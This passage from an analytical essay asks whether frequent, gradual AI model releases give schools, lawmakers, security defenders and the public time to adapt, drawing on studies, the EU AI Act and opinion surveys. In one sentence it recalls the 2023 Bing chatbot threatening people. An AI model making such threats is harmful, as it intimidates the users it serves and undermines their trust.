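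AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one experiment, 211 US undergraduates studied an unfamiliar subject with or without AI. Those who used AI knew more immediately afterward and a week later. But students who had mainly used it to draft an essay lost their advantage when they later wrote one alone.

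Another study used ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment on an online mathematics platform. Students began spending less time practicing text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than problems with graphs. They also did worse on text problems in supervised tests, relative to problems with graphs. Skipping practice probably still leads to worse test results, but graphs no longer discourage chatbot use as much, because newer models can read images.

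Research generally has trouble keeping up with new models. At least three of the 2026 studies in the review tested GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* warns that a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish their findings, so schools can't rely on studies of individual products.

Faster publication can make matters worse if the work is poor. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that combined the results of earlier studies of AI in education. All 39 reached positive conclusions, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

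The most useful finding is that students should use AI to learn rather than to avoid learning. This is more about students than about any one model, so it may stay true for GPT-6 and its successors. But by the time schools had reasonable evidence for it, students had spent nearly four years forming their own habits.

### European law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring than for spam filters. A chatbot that could help with almost anything did not fit this scheme well. Governments had begun to discuss rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but its success made the subject urgent. The European Parliament added duties for the developers of the underlying models in its June 2023 position, and negotiators agreed on the final rules that December.

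The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform the companies that build on them and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

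These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch and five days before GPT-5's. The Commission's power to enforce them with fines was due to start a year later, a month before GPT-6 Astra came out. ChatGPT influenced the law, but GPT-4's generation was nearly over when the duties took effect, and GPT-5's would be nearly over before the Commission could impose fines.

The Act is better suited to new abilities than this timetable suggests. It requires developers to assess each powerful model they release and does not list what models can do, so these duties can remain useful when the models change. The code of practice that explains the duties lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks to consider.

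The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations may go out of date sooner. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second International AI Safety Report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. One technique lets the model use more computing power while answering, which a threshold based on training doesn't count. The Commission can change the threshold and add models that fall below it, but only after it notices the need to do so.

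Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for firm evidence leave people exposed. The EU has faced both risks. Its 2021 proposal came early, and lawmakers had to rework it when the technology changed. Its rules for general-purpose models drew on experience with ChatGPT, but companies had released much stronger models by the time the rules applied. Outside the EU, most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

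### Computer security

In computer security, some preparation came before public release. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, to defenders, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Bernardi and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2024, hoping that defenders could use the best models to fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them with widely available ones.

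Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Of the three cases, this one is the strongest evidence of adaptation but weaker evidence of learning from public use. Defenders responded to a capability that Anthropic had found before the public could try it. The protection also depends on Fable's safeguards. If attackers can get round them, they gain abilities close to those of Mythos, and the buffer ends on the day Fable comes out.

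Even if the safeguards hold, other developers will catch up. Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models trailed the leading ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). That may be plenty of time for a company that can update its customers' phones overnight, but it is very little for a hospital with old equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports. Toner writes that the necessary changes could be extremely difficult in critical infrastructure, however good the warning.

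On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* warned defenders that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government before announcing them. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but brought their own move to newer US standards forward to the first half of 2027. The discoveries do not affect those standards.

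Withholding the methods gives defenders time, but nobody knows how much. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, so a third with similar models might too, much as students reproduced GPT-2 within months. An organisation also can't tell from the statement which of its systems are most exposed, so it can only replace the older cryptography everywhere, starting where a failure would do the most damage.

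It has something to switch to because cryptographers spent years preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. Without that work, most organisations could have done nothing useful in response to the same warning. A buffer is much more useful when a defence already exists and people only need to install it.

Stronger models will also be used to look for weaknesses in the replacements. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a new quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on some problems in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, found that the attack doesn't break those standards. The group expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to go ahead with the switch. Switching is therefore a suitable response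 to the discoveries made so far, and defenders have reasonable but incomplete grounds to expect that it will remain so as more are made.

### Does slow adoption give society time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think the rate of releases matters much less than this comparison assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and people's adoption of those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. A better model can appear overnight, but a company still has to find uses for it, retrain staff and reorganise work.

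Their historical example is electricity, whose benefits hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but gained a great deal once they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required new ways to hire, train and manage workers.

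Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it good at flagging cases that doctors had already recognised. Failures like this, along with regulation, make hospitals slow to adopt new systems.

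If they are right, six new models in a year don't force a hospital to adapt six times. It can ignore five of them.

User numbers seem to contradict this. ChatGPT gained about 300 million weekly users between April and October 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that in some countries over half the population uses it, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably less than 10%.

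Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such counts leave out how much people use generative AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used it, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Chatbots can also be free, whereas computers were expensive. This is a good answer to the headline figures, but the estimate of working hours predates agents that can finish a day's work alone, so it doesn't show that use is still so light at the end of 2026.

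Schools show a larger gap in the argument that small releases give society time to adapt. By 2025, more than half of students used AI for schoolwork, but most schools had not reorganised anything. When individuals can adopt a technology without their institution, its effects arrive as fast as individuals adopt it, and the institution's slowness adds to the problem.

Some of the fastest adopters also matter most for safety. Patel cited an estimate that Anthropic's own share of Claude use grew sharply during 2026. An AI company already has the staff, software and motive to use a new model immediately. Criminals can also move quickly because they don't need a regulator's approval and can tolerate tools that often fail. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

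The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs depends on slow change, but their argument about misuse depends on resilience, which means spreading defences across society. The essay warns that governments will be forced into harsher and less effective measures unless they invest heavily in resilience. This is close to Toner's position, and it means that slow adoption helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

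Slow adoption also weakens the case for frequent releases. A school or hospital that ignores five out of six models has more time to adapt, but it learns nothing from the five it ignores.

### Whether gradual change dulls alarm

Small steps could also make people too comfortable. Each model is only a little more capable than the last, so people may compare it with what they used three months ago and see nothing to worry about. If a model like GPT-6 Astra had appeared in 2022 with no predecessors, governments might have treated it as an emergency. A run of minor incidents could also make people take later ones less seriously, as false alarms do. In 2023, for example, people laughed off the Bing chatbot's threats.

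Americans appeared worried about AI in 2026 rather than numb to it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

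This counts against the strongest version of the worry, that frequent releases leave the public indifferent. But people may still follow what AI can do now without expecting it to go much further. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the general public and found that they largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Public releases may teach people about the current model well without doing much to prepare them for the one two releases later.

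Opinion also varies between countries that get much the same models. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a 32-country survey by Ipsos (2026), found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. The pace of releases can't explain that difference. Local politics, trust in government and hopes for economic growth probably explain more of it.

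None of these surveys can show whether gradual release reduced alarm, because nobody can poll a public that got GPT-6 without its predecessors. After a sudden launch, concern might have been the same 73%, or it might have been 95%. Even a steady rise in concern over several years wouldn't show the effect of gradual release, since job losses, news coverage and election campaigns also change people's minds.

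People can also tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without changing what they do. They may be thinking of electricity bills, a child's homework or human extinction, and may use a chatbot later the same day. Public alarm can lead to a moratorium in New York without leading to guidance for teachers, or to support for a law without the inspectors to enforce it. Pollsters could learn more by questioning the same people before and after each major launch, and by asking what they had changed at work or at home as well as how they felt.
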